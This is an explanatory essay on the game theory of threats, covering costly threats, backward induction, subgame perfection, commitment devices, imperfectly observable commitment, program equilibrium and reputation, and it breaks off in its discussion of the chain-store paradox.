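# Why carrying out a threat can be a dominated choice when committing to it is not

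## What is a threat, and why would a rational threatener back down once refused?

A threat is a demand backed by a penalty for refusing it. Threats occur in wage bargaining, lawsuits, price wars, blackmail and nuclear strategy. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, treats them all as versions of one situation. The threatener makes a demand, and the target can comply or refuse. If the target refuses, the threatener can punish (carry out the threat) or relent (let the matter drop).

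Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener. Strikers lose their wages, and a firm that starts a price war loses its own profits along with its rival's. By then the target has already refused, so the threatener gains nothing in return. A threatener who weighs only consequences would seem to do best by relenting, and a target who foresees this would seem to have no reason to comply. Yet the same threatener might have gained a lot if the target had expected punishment.

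The economist Thomas Schelling singled out this kind of threat in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). His examples are massive retaliation against small encroachments, bumping a car that does not yield the right of way, and calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. In each case the threatener has no incentive to carry out the act, either before the event or after it. But he may have an incentive to bind himself to it in advance, "because the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Below, a *costly threat* means one that would leave the threatener worse off if he carried it out than if he relented.

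### Warnings, pleasures and bluffs

Many statements of the form "if you do that, I will do this" describe what the speaker would do anyway, rather than threaten something the speaker would prefer not to do. Schelling says that a promise to fight if attacked, or a shop's promise to cut its price if a competitor does, only describes the speaker's own incentives. In *The Art of Commitment*, he contrasts two cases from the Second World War. Nobody supposed that Churchill had to check his calculations before saying that the British would fight on the beaches. Declaring war on Germany over an attack on Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and a country might have preferred not to go through with it.

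Philosophers of language draw the line between threat and warning differently. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller argues that a warning informs the hearer about a situation that already exists, while a threat tries to change the situation. "If you cross, the bridge will break" is a warning, and "If you take the last slice of pizza, I'll punch you" is a threat. If a bystander says "she'll punch you," that is a warning, because the bystander has no control over the punch. Schiller admits that the line blurs when speakers report their own settled intentions. Schelling's criterion is more useful for working out what a threatener does after a refusal, because it depends on what the speaker would then prefer to do, not on the type of speech act. By that criterion, a creditor who says he will sue, and would make money by suing, is only giving a warning.

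Some threateners would enjoy imposing the penalty. Schiller points out that a sadist who gets a thrill from violence makes a credible threatener, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling (1980) mentions deliberately giving sadists the power to punish because they will have a motive to use it. These cases pose no puzzle, because the payoffs in a game should cover everything a player cares about, including spite and satisfaction. Carrying out a threat therefore counts as a sacrifice only if it leaves the threatener worse off on balance.

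A bluff is harder to classify because a threatener can bluff about two things, one of which is the payoffs. Schelling describes threateners who pretend that punishing would do them little harm, pretend to believe this mistakenly, or feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to themselves. Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", which Schiller cites, was a plan of this sort, in which the North Vietnamese were to hear that nobody could restrain the president when he was angry.

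A threatener can also bluff about the policy. "Issuing a threat" can mean just saying the words, which anyone can do without being bound by them. It can also mean adopting a policy of punishing refusal and making that policy known, so that punishment really will follow. Someone who says the words without having the policy is bluffing, even if everything they say about costs is true. Schelling asks what a threat could be beyond an assertion that works by the power of suggestion, and answers that it must involve some notion of commitment, "real or fake". In his example, a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. Schelling says that whether you hand it over depends on whether you know he has arranged to have to do it. Below, "issuing a threat" means adopting and announcing the policy.

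### A game with three endings

A threat can be modelled as a small game in which the threatener has made a demand and the target chooses first. The numbers in brackets are payoffs, the threatener's before the target's.

```
Target
 |
 |-- comply ------------------------>  ( 4,  -4)
 |
 |-- refuse --> Threatener
                 |
                 |-- relent -------->  ( 0,   0)
                 |
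                 |-- punish -------->  (-1, -10)
```

Each side gets 0 if no threat is made. Compliance moves 4 units from the target to the threatener. Punishment costs the target 10 and the threatener 1. These payoffs meet the conditions for extortion in the Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations*. Compliance is the best outcome for the threatener and leaves the target worse off than if no threat had been made. Punishment leaves both worse off than if no threat had been made, and leaves the threatener worse off than backing down.

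A table can show the same game by listing each player's *strategies*, which are complete plans covering every decision the player might face. The threatener makes only one decision, and only after a refusal, so its strategies are "punish if refused" and "relent if refused".

| Threatener's plan | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Punish if refused | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Relent if refused | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

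One option *strictly dominates* another if it does better whatever the other player does. It *weakly dominates* if it never does worse and does better in at least one case. In the tree, the target has already refused when the threatener decides, so punishing, which brings −1, is worse than relenting, which brings 0. The table compares plans across the target's possible choices. The two plans tie at 4 in the left-hand column, where the target complies, and "punish if refused" does one unit worse only if the target refuses. "Relent if refused" therefore dominates it only weakly.

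Because of that tie, the threat passes the most widely used test in game theory, which is whether the players' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose the threatener plans to punish refusal and the target complies. The target would fall from −4 to −10 by refusing, and the threatener gets 4 under either plan, so neither gains by changing and this is an equilibrium. Now suppose the threatener plans to relent and the target refuses. The target would fall from 0 to −4 by complying, and the threatener would fall from 0 to −1 by punishing, so this is also an equilibrium. The other two combinations are not equilibria, because the target would rather comply if punishment is certain and refuse if there is none. If neither player randomises, the game therefore has two equilibria, (punish, comply) and (relent, refuse). The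 threatener prefers the first, which gives it 4 instead of 0.

The same structure appears in the theory of monopoly. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) describes an incumbent firm that earns 300 if a rival stays out of its market. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market and earn 50, or start a price war and earn 0. The rival gets 40 from a shared market and −10 from a war. "Stay out" with "fight if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "enter" with "share". The equilibrium with the threat again depends on a tie, because if the rival stays out, the incumbent earns 300 whether it planned to fight or share.

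### Reasoning back from the refusal

The strategy pair (punish, comply) looks wrong because the target gives in to avoid a punishment that the threatener would not inflict if it had to choose. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, traces the problem to when the Nash definition tests the players' strategies. Each strategy must be optimal at the start of the game, given the other, but a player need not still want to follow it partway through. If the target complies, the plan to punish is *off path*, meaning that it applies to a situation that does not arise. The plan therefore does not reduce the threatener's payoff, even though carrying it out would, and it still leads the target to comply.

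The remedy is *backward induction*, which means solving the game from its last decision back to its first. The threatener decides last and gets 0 from relenting and −1 from punishing, so it relents. The target therefore gets 0 from refusing and −4 from complying, so it refuses. The solution is (relent, refuse), and both sides get 0.

Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a general definition. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision, where the player on move knows exactly what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. A set of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The game here has two subgames, the whole tree and the threatener's choice after a refusal. (Punish, comply) is a Nash equilibrium in the whole tree but not in the smaller subgame, where the threatener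 does better by relenting. (Relent, refuse) is a Nash equilibrium in both, so it is subgame perfect.

One can also reach this result by letting the target make mistakes, which is a separate argument, as Rasmusen stresses. Say that a target who means to comply refuses by accident with some small probability ε. The plan to punish then earns 4(1 − ε) − ε on average, and the plan to relent earns 4(1 − ε). Relenting comes out ahead by ε. However rare the slip, the tie has gone, and with it the threatener's willingness to stay with the plan. (Whether a process of trial and error would notice so small a difference is another matter.)

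In an example from Slantchev, the simpler test fails to distinguish a threat that its maker would drop from one that its maker would carry out. A challenger decides whether to escalate a dispute, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to attack. The challenger loses 10 by backing down at that last stage. A weak challenger would lose 12 by attacking, so it would back down, while a tough challenger would lose only 1, so it would attack. Both versions of the game have the same three Nash equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising), so these equilibria don't distinguish the two threats. Backward induction does, because it predicts that the defender would resist the weak challenger, who therefore never escalates, but would give way to the tough one.

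Announcing the threat does not help. If the game began with a move in which the threatener either announced "refuse and I will punish" or kept quiet, both choices would lead to copies of the same game with the same payoffs, and the threatener would relent in both. Rasmusen makes the same point about his incumbent, whose announcement a potential entrant would ignore.

Making the penalty more frightening doesn't help either. Rasmusen analyzes a lawsuit that the plaintiff expects to lose money on at trial and brings only in the hope of a settlement. If the defendant rejects the offer, the plaintiff does better to give up than to go to court. The defendant knows this and rejects every offer, so the plaintiff never sues. This holds however large the defendant's legal costs would be, although people often assume that those costs are why defendants settle. Similarly, the threatener in the running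 game would still back down if the target's −10 were −10,000.

### What the verdict takes for granted

The argument for (relent, refuse) is short and valid, but it needs several assumptions, and actual threats often break one or more of them.

This argument assumes that the target knows the threatener's payoffs and knows that the threatener will act on them. If the target is unsure of either, complying can be the better choice. Suppose the target puts probability *q* on facing someone who would punish. The target loses 10*q* on average by refusing and 4 by complying, so it should comply once *q* exceeds 40 per cent. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she would press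 it. A larger penalty reduces the amount of doubt that a threatener needs to create, but it makes no difference if the target is certain that the threat won't be carried out. Rasmusen thinks that this kind of incomplete information is probably the most important reason why nuisance suits exist.

The game is also played only once, with nobody watching. A threatener who expects to meet other targets later may gain from punishing this one, and the −1 would not include that gain. The chain-store game, in which one firm faces a series of possible entrants, is the standard model of this effect.

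The tree also gives the threatener a real choice after the target refuses. If the threatener had handed that choice to someone else beforehand, or arranged to be fined more than 1 for backing down, the same backward reasoning would lead the target to comply.

The least visible assumption behind backward induction is what economists call *sequential rationality*, which means that at each point a player picks whatever is best from there on. Rasmusen describes it as combining ignoring sunk costs with expecting to keep choosing this way. A threatener who reasons like this compares −1 for punishing with 0 for backing down, and backs down. Even if it adopted a policy of punishing earlier, and the policy was a good bet at the time, neither fact affects its choice. Most of economics treats this as part of what "rational" means. Some philosophers and decision theorists do not, and for them whether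 to punish remains an open question even in this game.

### When the threatener can come back

In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) found that a threatener who would be worse off carrying out a threat extracts nothing, even if it could return every month for more money and so has more to gain from being believed. Their model assumes that the threatener cannot commit to punishing a victim who refuses or to sparing one who pays. It also assumes that the threatener can carry out the threat only once, as with revealing a secret.

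The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) analyze a model of this kind. In each period the victim chooses a payment, possibly zero, and the threatener then decides whether to carry out the threat. If the threatener does, the game ends, the threatener gets *b*, which may be positive or negative, and the victim loses *v*, which is larger than *b*. Both players discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a unit next period is worth δ units now.

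Suppose *b*, the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat, is negative. The victim will pay only if refusing would lead the threatener to carry it out. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat gives the threatener *b* and ends the game, so no later payment can make up for the loss. Doing nothing gives at least zero, since nobody can make the threatener pay. The threatener therefore never carries out the threat, and the victim never pays. This argument doesn't rely on a last period, so it also holds over an infinite horizon.

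When *b* is positive, the threatener wants to execute the threat, but it still cannot get the victim to pay over a fixed number of periods. In the last period, the threatener has nothing left to wait for, so it executes whether or not the victim has paid, and the victim therefore pays nothing. In the period before, the threatener knows that waiting will bring no payment, so it executes then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the victim pays nothing and the threatener executes in the first. This threat fails because paying would not protect the victim, unlike the costly threat, which failed because the threatener would not punish a refusal.

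The profitable threat can succeed only if the horizon is unlimited. A payment of *p* in every period is worth *p*/(1 − δ) in total. The victim is willing to keep paying as long as that total does not exceed *v*, and the threatener is willing to hold off as long as it is at least *b*, so the slides give a range for *p* from (1 − δ)*b* to (1 − δ)*v*. Suppose that execution brings the threatener *b* = 1, costs the victim *v* = 10, and δ is 0.9. Payments of between 0.1 and 1 per period can then prevent execution. (The lower end is slightly too low, because a threatener who has already received this period's payment has only the later ones to lose. The minimum is really (1 − δ)*b*/δ, or about 0.11.) The victim keeps paying because it expects one missed payment to end the arrangement and bring immediate execution, and the threatener is restrained, as Shavell and Spier put it, by the expectation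 of future payments. Success is not assured, because paying nothing and suffering execution at once is also an equilibrium.

Research on blackmail examines the difficulty of sparing a victim who pays. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, presents a dynamic model of a blackmailer who cannot credibly promise not to come back for more. Extortion can still succeed under certain conditions, and the payment includes a premium that compensates the blackmailer for keeping the secret rather than taking the money and revealing it anyway.

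The negative result for threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out also depends on the threat being all or nothing. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin 2004) models a threatener who can take a visible step that leads to war with only a small probability, like firing a shot over someone's head. Schwarz and Sonin show that such a threatener may be able to extract a steady stream of payments, and possibly everything the victim would give to avoid war, even though war would hurt both sides. With the payoffs of the running game, a 1 per cent risk of punishment lowers the threatener's expected payoff by 0.01. If disaster does not follow, the game continues and later payments can make up for that risk, whereas a single final act of execution rules out later payments. This requires that the threatener can keep taking such steps without limit. Schwarz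 and Sonin note that if the threatener can do harm only a finite number of times, the victim pays nothing in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

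## How can committing to a threat be the best choice when carrying it out is not?

The arguments that a self-damaging threat will fail all depend on the threatener being free to relent after the target refuses. Suppose the threatener can give up this freedom beforehand. The game then has a new first move, in which the threatener either binds itself to punish refusal or stays free. The target sees this choice before answering.

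```
Threatener
 |
 |-- bind -------> Target
 |                  |-- comply -->  ( 4,  -4)
 |                  |-- refuse -->  (-1, -10)
 |
 |-- stay free --> Target
                    |-- comply -->  ( 4,  -4)
                    |-- refuse --> Threatener
                                    |-- relent -->  ( 0,   0)
                                    |-- punish -->  (-1, -10)
```

The lower half is the original game. The upper half has the same payoffs, but the threatener has no decision left after a refusal, so punishment follows automatically.

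The target now has four possible plans, because each plan combines a response to a bound threatener with a response to a free one. The table shows the threatener's payoff against each plan.

| Threatener's plan | Always comply | Comply only if bound | Comply only if free | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay free, relent if refused | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stay free, punish if refused | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |

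No other plan, or random mixture of the other plans, even weakly dominates binding, because binding earns 4 against a target that complies only with bound threateners, while staying free earns at most 0. Binding doesn't dominate staying free either. Against a target that always refuses, binding earns −1 and staying free can earn 0, so the better choice depends on the target. For a threatener who stays free, planning to relent still weakly dominates planning to punish.

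Backward induction also shows that binding is the threatener's best choice. A target facing a bound threatener loses 4 by complying and 10 by refusing, so it complies. If the threatener stays free, the original game follows and the target refuses. The threatener therefore expects 4 from binding and 0 from staying free, so it binds. The threat is part of the subgame-perfect solution when binding is possible, although it was not in the original game.

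The new game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the target refuses everyone and the threatener, foreseeing this, stays free. It depends on the target's plan to refuse even a bound threatener, which would cost the target 10 when complying would cost 4. This is the original problem with the roles exchanged. Now the target has the plan that it would not want to carry out, and subgame perfection removes it for the same reason. (A target that could bind itself first would be in a different position.)

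The size of the penalty made no difference when the target was sure that the threatener would relent. If the threatener is bound, the penalty has to exceed the 4 that the target would lose by complying, but it does not have to exceed what the threatener would lose by imposing it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, remarks that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may work if the other driver believes it. Backward induction would still select binding if the threatener stood to lose 50 instead of 1, because it relies on the least believable part of the model, the prediction that the target never refuses.

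### How often must targets comply?

Real targets sometimes refuse. They may miss the message, doubt the commitment, or hate giving in more than the payoffs allow for. Let *g* be the threatener's gain when a target complies, *c* its cost of carrying out the threat, and *q* the probability that a target complies. Binding earns *g* with probability *q* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*. If staying free earns nothing, binding is the better policy when

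*qg* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the *break-even compliance rate*. In the running game it is 1/(4 + 1), or one in five. If 20 targets in 100 comply, they bring in 80 units, and punishing the other 80 costs 80 units. If 30 comply, the threatener makes a profit of 50 even though it carries out 70 punishments, each at a loss. With an execution cost of 4 the rate would be a half, and with a cost of 16 it would be four in five. The harm to the target isn't in the formula and matters only through its effect on *q*.

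Making a binding commitment may cost something, such as the expense of building a device or advertising it. If the threatener pays *k* whatever the target does, the policy is worthwhile when *q* > (*c* + *k*)/(*g* + *c*). Each unit of *k* raises this threshold by 20 percentage points in the running game, so it is 40 per cent when *k* is 1. When *k* is 4, the threatener would do no better than break even, even if every target complied.

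The threshold also rises, and binding becomes less attractive, if some targets would give in to a threatener that has not bound itself. If a share *r* of them would, staying free and relenting when refused earns *rg* on average. Binding has to earn more than that, so the threshold becomes (*c* + *k* + *rg*)/(*g* + *c*). If one target in ten would give in to an unbound threatener and binding costs nothing, the threatener needs 28 per cent to comply instead of 20.

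The formula evaluates the policy *ex ante*, before the target has answered. *Ex post*, once a particular target has refused, punishing yields a payoff 1 lower than relenting would, however high *q* was.

### The power to bind oneself

Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on moves of this kind. He calls it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to get it for $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house, so he won't believe a claim that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Without deceiving the seller, the buyer has made $16,000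 his real limit, and the seller must accept it or lose the sale.

Schelling compares this with the doctrine of the "last clear chance" in accident law. Before a collision, one driver may become unable to prevent it while the other still can. A commitment leaves the last clear chance with the other party. In the upper half of the tree, that chance is the target's choice, after which nobody can prevent the punishment.

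Schelling points out that the seller can undo the buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party should accept, since it collects nothing if the sale falls through. To guard against this, Schelling suggests making the third party hard to reach or betting with many people at once.

After the target refuses, both sides prefer (0, 0) to (−1, −10), so, as Schelling notes, both have an interest in undoing the commitment. A target who expects them to undo it will refuse. The commitment must therefore be one that the threatener cannot undo alone and the two parties cannot undo together.

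The commitment also has to make clear what counts as a refusal. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent advances in steps too small to trigger the threatened response. He imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order, none of which is plainly an invasion. A target can also dispute what a demand means. Schelling's example is a demand for "proportionate contributions", which has several meanings, so the threatener's own supporters cannot tell whether the target has met it.

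Klein and O'Flaherty (1993) formalize some of Schelling's ideas in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*. *Credible Threats* (2025), which develops a different theory based on beliefs, says their work focuses on the threatener's commitment power. The added first move in the tree is a simple way to represent that power. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins describes such moves in general as turning a one-stage game into a two-stage game, and requires a commitment to be observable and irreversible.

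### What each device changes in the tree

A *commitment device* is anything that, before the target chooses, removes or penalises the option to relent. The most direct kind removes it. Slantchev works through an example in which two countries decide at the same time whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium that he finds most reasonable, each escalates with a probability of 20 per cent and expects −0.2 on average. But if one country first destroys its own means of holding back, its opponent can only choose between losing 1 by holding back and losing 5 by escalating, so it holds back and the first country gains 1. Slantchev adds that people often make the mistake of destroying their opponent's means of retreat instead of their own, as in the *Iliad*, where the Trojans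 keep trying to set fire to the ships in which the Greeks could have gone home.

*Delegation* keeps the branch but gives the decision to someone else. Suppose the threatener hires an agent who earns a fee for every punishment and loses nothing by carrying it out. The threatener still loses 1 when the agent punishes, but that loss no longer affects the decision. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private driver, because it more obviously has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Slantchev mentions Cold War proposals to give the Germans direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, on the grounds that the Germans could commit more credibly than the Americans to using them against an invasion. Delegation fails if the target doesn't believe that the agent controls the decision. Slantchev suggests that a leader used to totalitarian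 government may not accept that Congress can constrain a president.

A threatener can also *stake a penalty* on its own firmness. If it forfeits *s* by relenting, its payoff from relenting falls from 0 to −*s*, and no other payoff changes. In the running game, a stake above 1 makes punishing a refusal better than relenting, while a stake below 1 leaves relenting the better choice. The threatener never loses the larger stake, because the target either complies or is punished, but it incurs the issuing cost *k* every time it makes the threat.

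Staking something on a threat may not prevent war if the target doesn't know the threatener's payoffs. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a state that may or may not value a territory enough to fight for it, and a challenger that does not know which. The state can publicly stake its reputation on fighting. Political scientists call the resulting loss from backing down an *audience cost*. If this cost is too small, states that would back down make the same declarations as states that would fight, so a challenger that tests a suspected bluff sometimes meets a state that fights. If the cost is large enough, even a state that doesn't value the territory enough to fight for it will fight to avoid the cost. This improves deterrence, but it causes additional wars with challengers that no threat would deter. Sawada and colleagues also judge the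 evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to commit a state to fighting to be weaker than the evidence that they exist.

They propose that the state instead commit to a rule, perhaps by law, before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which costly and visible actions the state will take at each level of resolve, but leaves it free to fight or back down. When the state can't generate large audience costs, the rule leaves it better off on average and makes war less likely. The actions can have low costs because the rule determines what they signal, so they no longer have to be too costly for a bluffer to imitate.

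Under *automatic execution*, a refusal triggers the punishment without any further choice by the threatener. Many countries have procedures that impose import tariffs automatically when another country subsidises its exports. Slantchev regards a fully automatic military response as far more dangerous, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. In the tree, false alarms add a risk of punishment after compliance. If that risk is *f*, and a target that has already paid loses another 10, complying costs it 4 + 10*f* on average, while refusing still costs 10. False alarms therefore harm people who did what the threatener asked and weaken the reason to comply. At a rate of 60 per cent, complying costs as much on average as refusing.

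The threatener can instead *leave something to chance*, in Schelling's phrase, by making punishment follow a refusal only with some probability *p*. As with a target that is unsure about the threatener, complying remains the better choice while *p* is above 40 per cent. Just above that level, the threatener loses about 0.4 on average from a refusal instead of 1, and the break-even compliance rate falls from 20 per cent to about 9. But at that level of risk the target is close to indifferent, so fewer targets may comply. The threatener must also bind itself to the lottery, because after a refusal it would rather not hold one. Without any commitment device, the threatener's concern for its reputation with later targets may take the place of a stake.

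### Commitments that the target cannot see clearly

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will contaminate the whole atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. The machine can only punish an American attack, not deter it, because the Soviets have not told the Americans that it exists.

If the target can't tell whether the threatener has bound itself, it must give the same answer in both halves of the tree. The two middle columns of the table then disappear, leaving "always comply" and "always refuse". Against these, binding earns the threatener 4 or −1, while staying free and relenting earns it 4 or 0. Hidden binding is therefore weakly dominated, just as the plan to punish was in the original game. If binding also reduces the threatener's payoff by any amount, it is strictly dominated.

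One might expect an almost perfect view of the commitment to be almost as good as a perfect one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. His example is a firm that chooses its output before its rival does. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use these payoffs, with the leading firm's first:

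| Leader's output | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Moderate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, it answers high output by producing little and moderate output by producing a moderate amount. The leader therefore chooses high output and gets 2. Now suppose the follower occasionally sees the wrong output. A follower that is certain the leader chose high output should treat any sighting of moderate output as an error and still produce little. But if the follower will produce little whatever it sees, the leader does better to choose moderate output and get 3. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose high output. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to produce a moderate amount and get 1 each, the same outcome as if they had chosen simultaneously.

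The same thing happens in the running example once binding reduces the threatener's payoff. A target that is certain the threatener will bind itself should comply even when the threatener appears unbound, so the threatener can avoid that loss by not binding itself.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the noise is small, his example always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome, and so does the running example. Suppose that binding reduces the threatener's payoff by 0.5 and that the target misperceives whether the threatener is bound 1 per cent of the time. In this equilibrium the threatener binds about 98.5 per cent of the time. The target always complies when the threatener looks bound, and complies about 87 per cent of the time when it looks free.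 The threatener's expected payoff is about 3.49, compared with 3.5 under perfect observation. Because the threatener occasionally stays free, the target has a reason to heed what it sees. When the threatener looks free, there is still a 40 per cent chance that it is bound, which makes the target indifferent between complying and refusing.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two theories for choosing among equilibria and found that the combination favours the one near the commitment outcome. Oechssler and Schlag studied populations that adjust their behaviour gradually, and found that most of the processes they examined can lead to the outcome without commitment, often as the only long-run result. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, objects to the reasoning that makes the follower dismiss surprising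 evidence. If an observation had only one chance in 10,000 of occurring after the expected move, Kim thinks it more reasonable for the follower to suppose that the first mover moved differently. Allowing the follower to draw that inference restores the first mover's advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students. Each treatment had 20 first movers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. When the second mover received a wrong signal 1 per cent of the time, 13 of the 20 chose the commitment action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When 10 per cent of signals were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. Play moved towards commitment with experience, the opposite of what Bagwell's argument suggests, though the experiment was short and the game simple.

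Commitment can also lose its value when the follower must pay to observe the leader's move. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small charge makes equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if the move were invisible. The follower has no reason to pay because they already know what the leader will do, and the leader has no reason to commit if nobody is watching. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that fully preserves this value when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

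### Programs that read each other

A commitment can also depend on the other player's commitment, but if each player will commit only if the other does, neither can begin. Computer programs offer a way around this if each player submits a program to act for them and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player gains by replacing their own program.

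The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's text, and neither player can change its program after reading the other's. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

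*A commitment folk theorem* (2007), by Kalai and co-authors, shows that in two-player games, a suitable set of commitment devices makes every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs possible in equilibrium. A pair is *feasible* if some combination of actions, perhaps chosen by a joint lottery, produces it. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. To support such a pair, each player can choose a device that plays that player's part in the chosen outcome if the other player has chosen the matching device, and otherwise keeps the other player's payoff as low as possible. Neither player then gains by switching to another device.

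Many of these outcomes favor one player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players' programs could use a shared coin toss to choose between two outcomes. Half the time, the first player defects while the second cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second player accepts this because choosing any other program would trigger permanent defection and leave it with at most 1.

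The running game allows an even more one-sided result. A threatener committed to punishing refusal can limit the target's payoff to −4, since the target's best reply is to comply. A target committed to refusing can limit the threatener's payoff to 0. The theorem therefore permits full extortion at (4, −4), no extortion at (0, 0), and a compromise at (2, −2) in which a coin toss decides whether the target pays, but it gives no reason to expect one of these over the others.

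The commitments in the theorem are called voluntary because each player may play the original game without using a device. This gives the target little protection, because the threatener's device can punish a target without a device just as it would any other target that refuses to pay. The harm that punishing would do to the threatener doesn't limit how lopsided the outcome can be either, because in equilibrium the target pays and the threatener never has to punish.

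## When does reputation make it worth carrying a threat out?

In a single encounter, punishing a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. If later targets learn how the threatener treated this one, punishing the refusal may lead them to comply.

Suppose the threatener plays the running game over and over, each time with a new target who knows everything that has happened so far. Targets comply as long as the threatener has never relented, and refuse once it has. The threatener punishes refusals as long as it has never relented, and relents every time after that. If a target refuses, punishing costs 1 now and preserves a gain of 4 in every later encounter. Relenting costs nothing now and earns nothing afterwards. If a unit gained in the next encounter is worth δ units now, punishing is at least as good as relenting when

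−1 + 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/5.

When δ is 0.9, the later compliance is worth 36. The present encounter carries a share 1 − δ of the total weight, and all later ones together carry δ. The threatener weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 4 in those proportions, so the threshold of one in five equals the break-even compliance rate.

These plans are subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/5. A threatener that has never relented gains by punishing. One that has relented can't regain anyone's compliance by punishing, so it does better to relent again. Once the threatener counts later encounters, carrying out the threat no longer leaves it worse off, so the threat becomes a warning by Schelling's criterion. Shavell and Spier's blackmailer could not gain from later encounters, because carrying out the threat ended the game.

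Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, state the same condition in general form for a firm that fights new rivals, but they don't think the endless game predicts much. In another of its equilibria, every target refuses and the threatener never punishes, whatever has happened before. Uncountably many equilibria lie in between. With δ at 0.9, for example, every tenth target could refuse without being punished while the rest complied. If neither side randomises, no punishment ever takes place, so the model cannot explain price wars.

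The *folk theorem* for repeated games shows that this abundance is general. If the same two players meet without end and care enough about the future, then under mild conditions subgame-perfect equilibria can produce the same range of average payoffs as the commitment devices of Kalai and co-authors, except that each player must get strictly more than the minimum it could secure. The players might settle on (2, −2), with the target paying half the time, or on (1, −3), which requires a punishment in about 18 per cent of encounters and leaves both worse off. To make costly punishments believable, the equilibrium has to reward a player for inflicting them or penalise it for failing to. Here, a threatener that relents can lose its later payments.

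### The chain-store paradox

Reputation can justify punishing a rival only if there are later encounters for it to influence. Selten asked in 1978 what happens when everyone knows which encounter is the last. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) sets out Selten's example. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, in turn, one rival decides whether to enter the market. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, each earns 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if it fights.

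Reasoning backward from the last town implies that the chain should never fight, although intuition suggests fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share, and the twentieth rival will enter whatever happened earlier. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore cannot influence the twentieth rival, so the chain shares there as well, and the nineteenth rival enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain earns 40 in total, instead of the 100 it would have earned if its threat had worked. In the running game, a threatener facing 20 targets gets 0 instead of 80.

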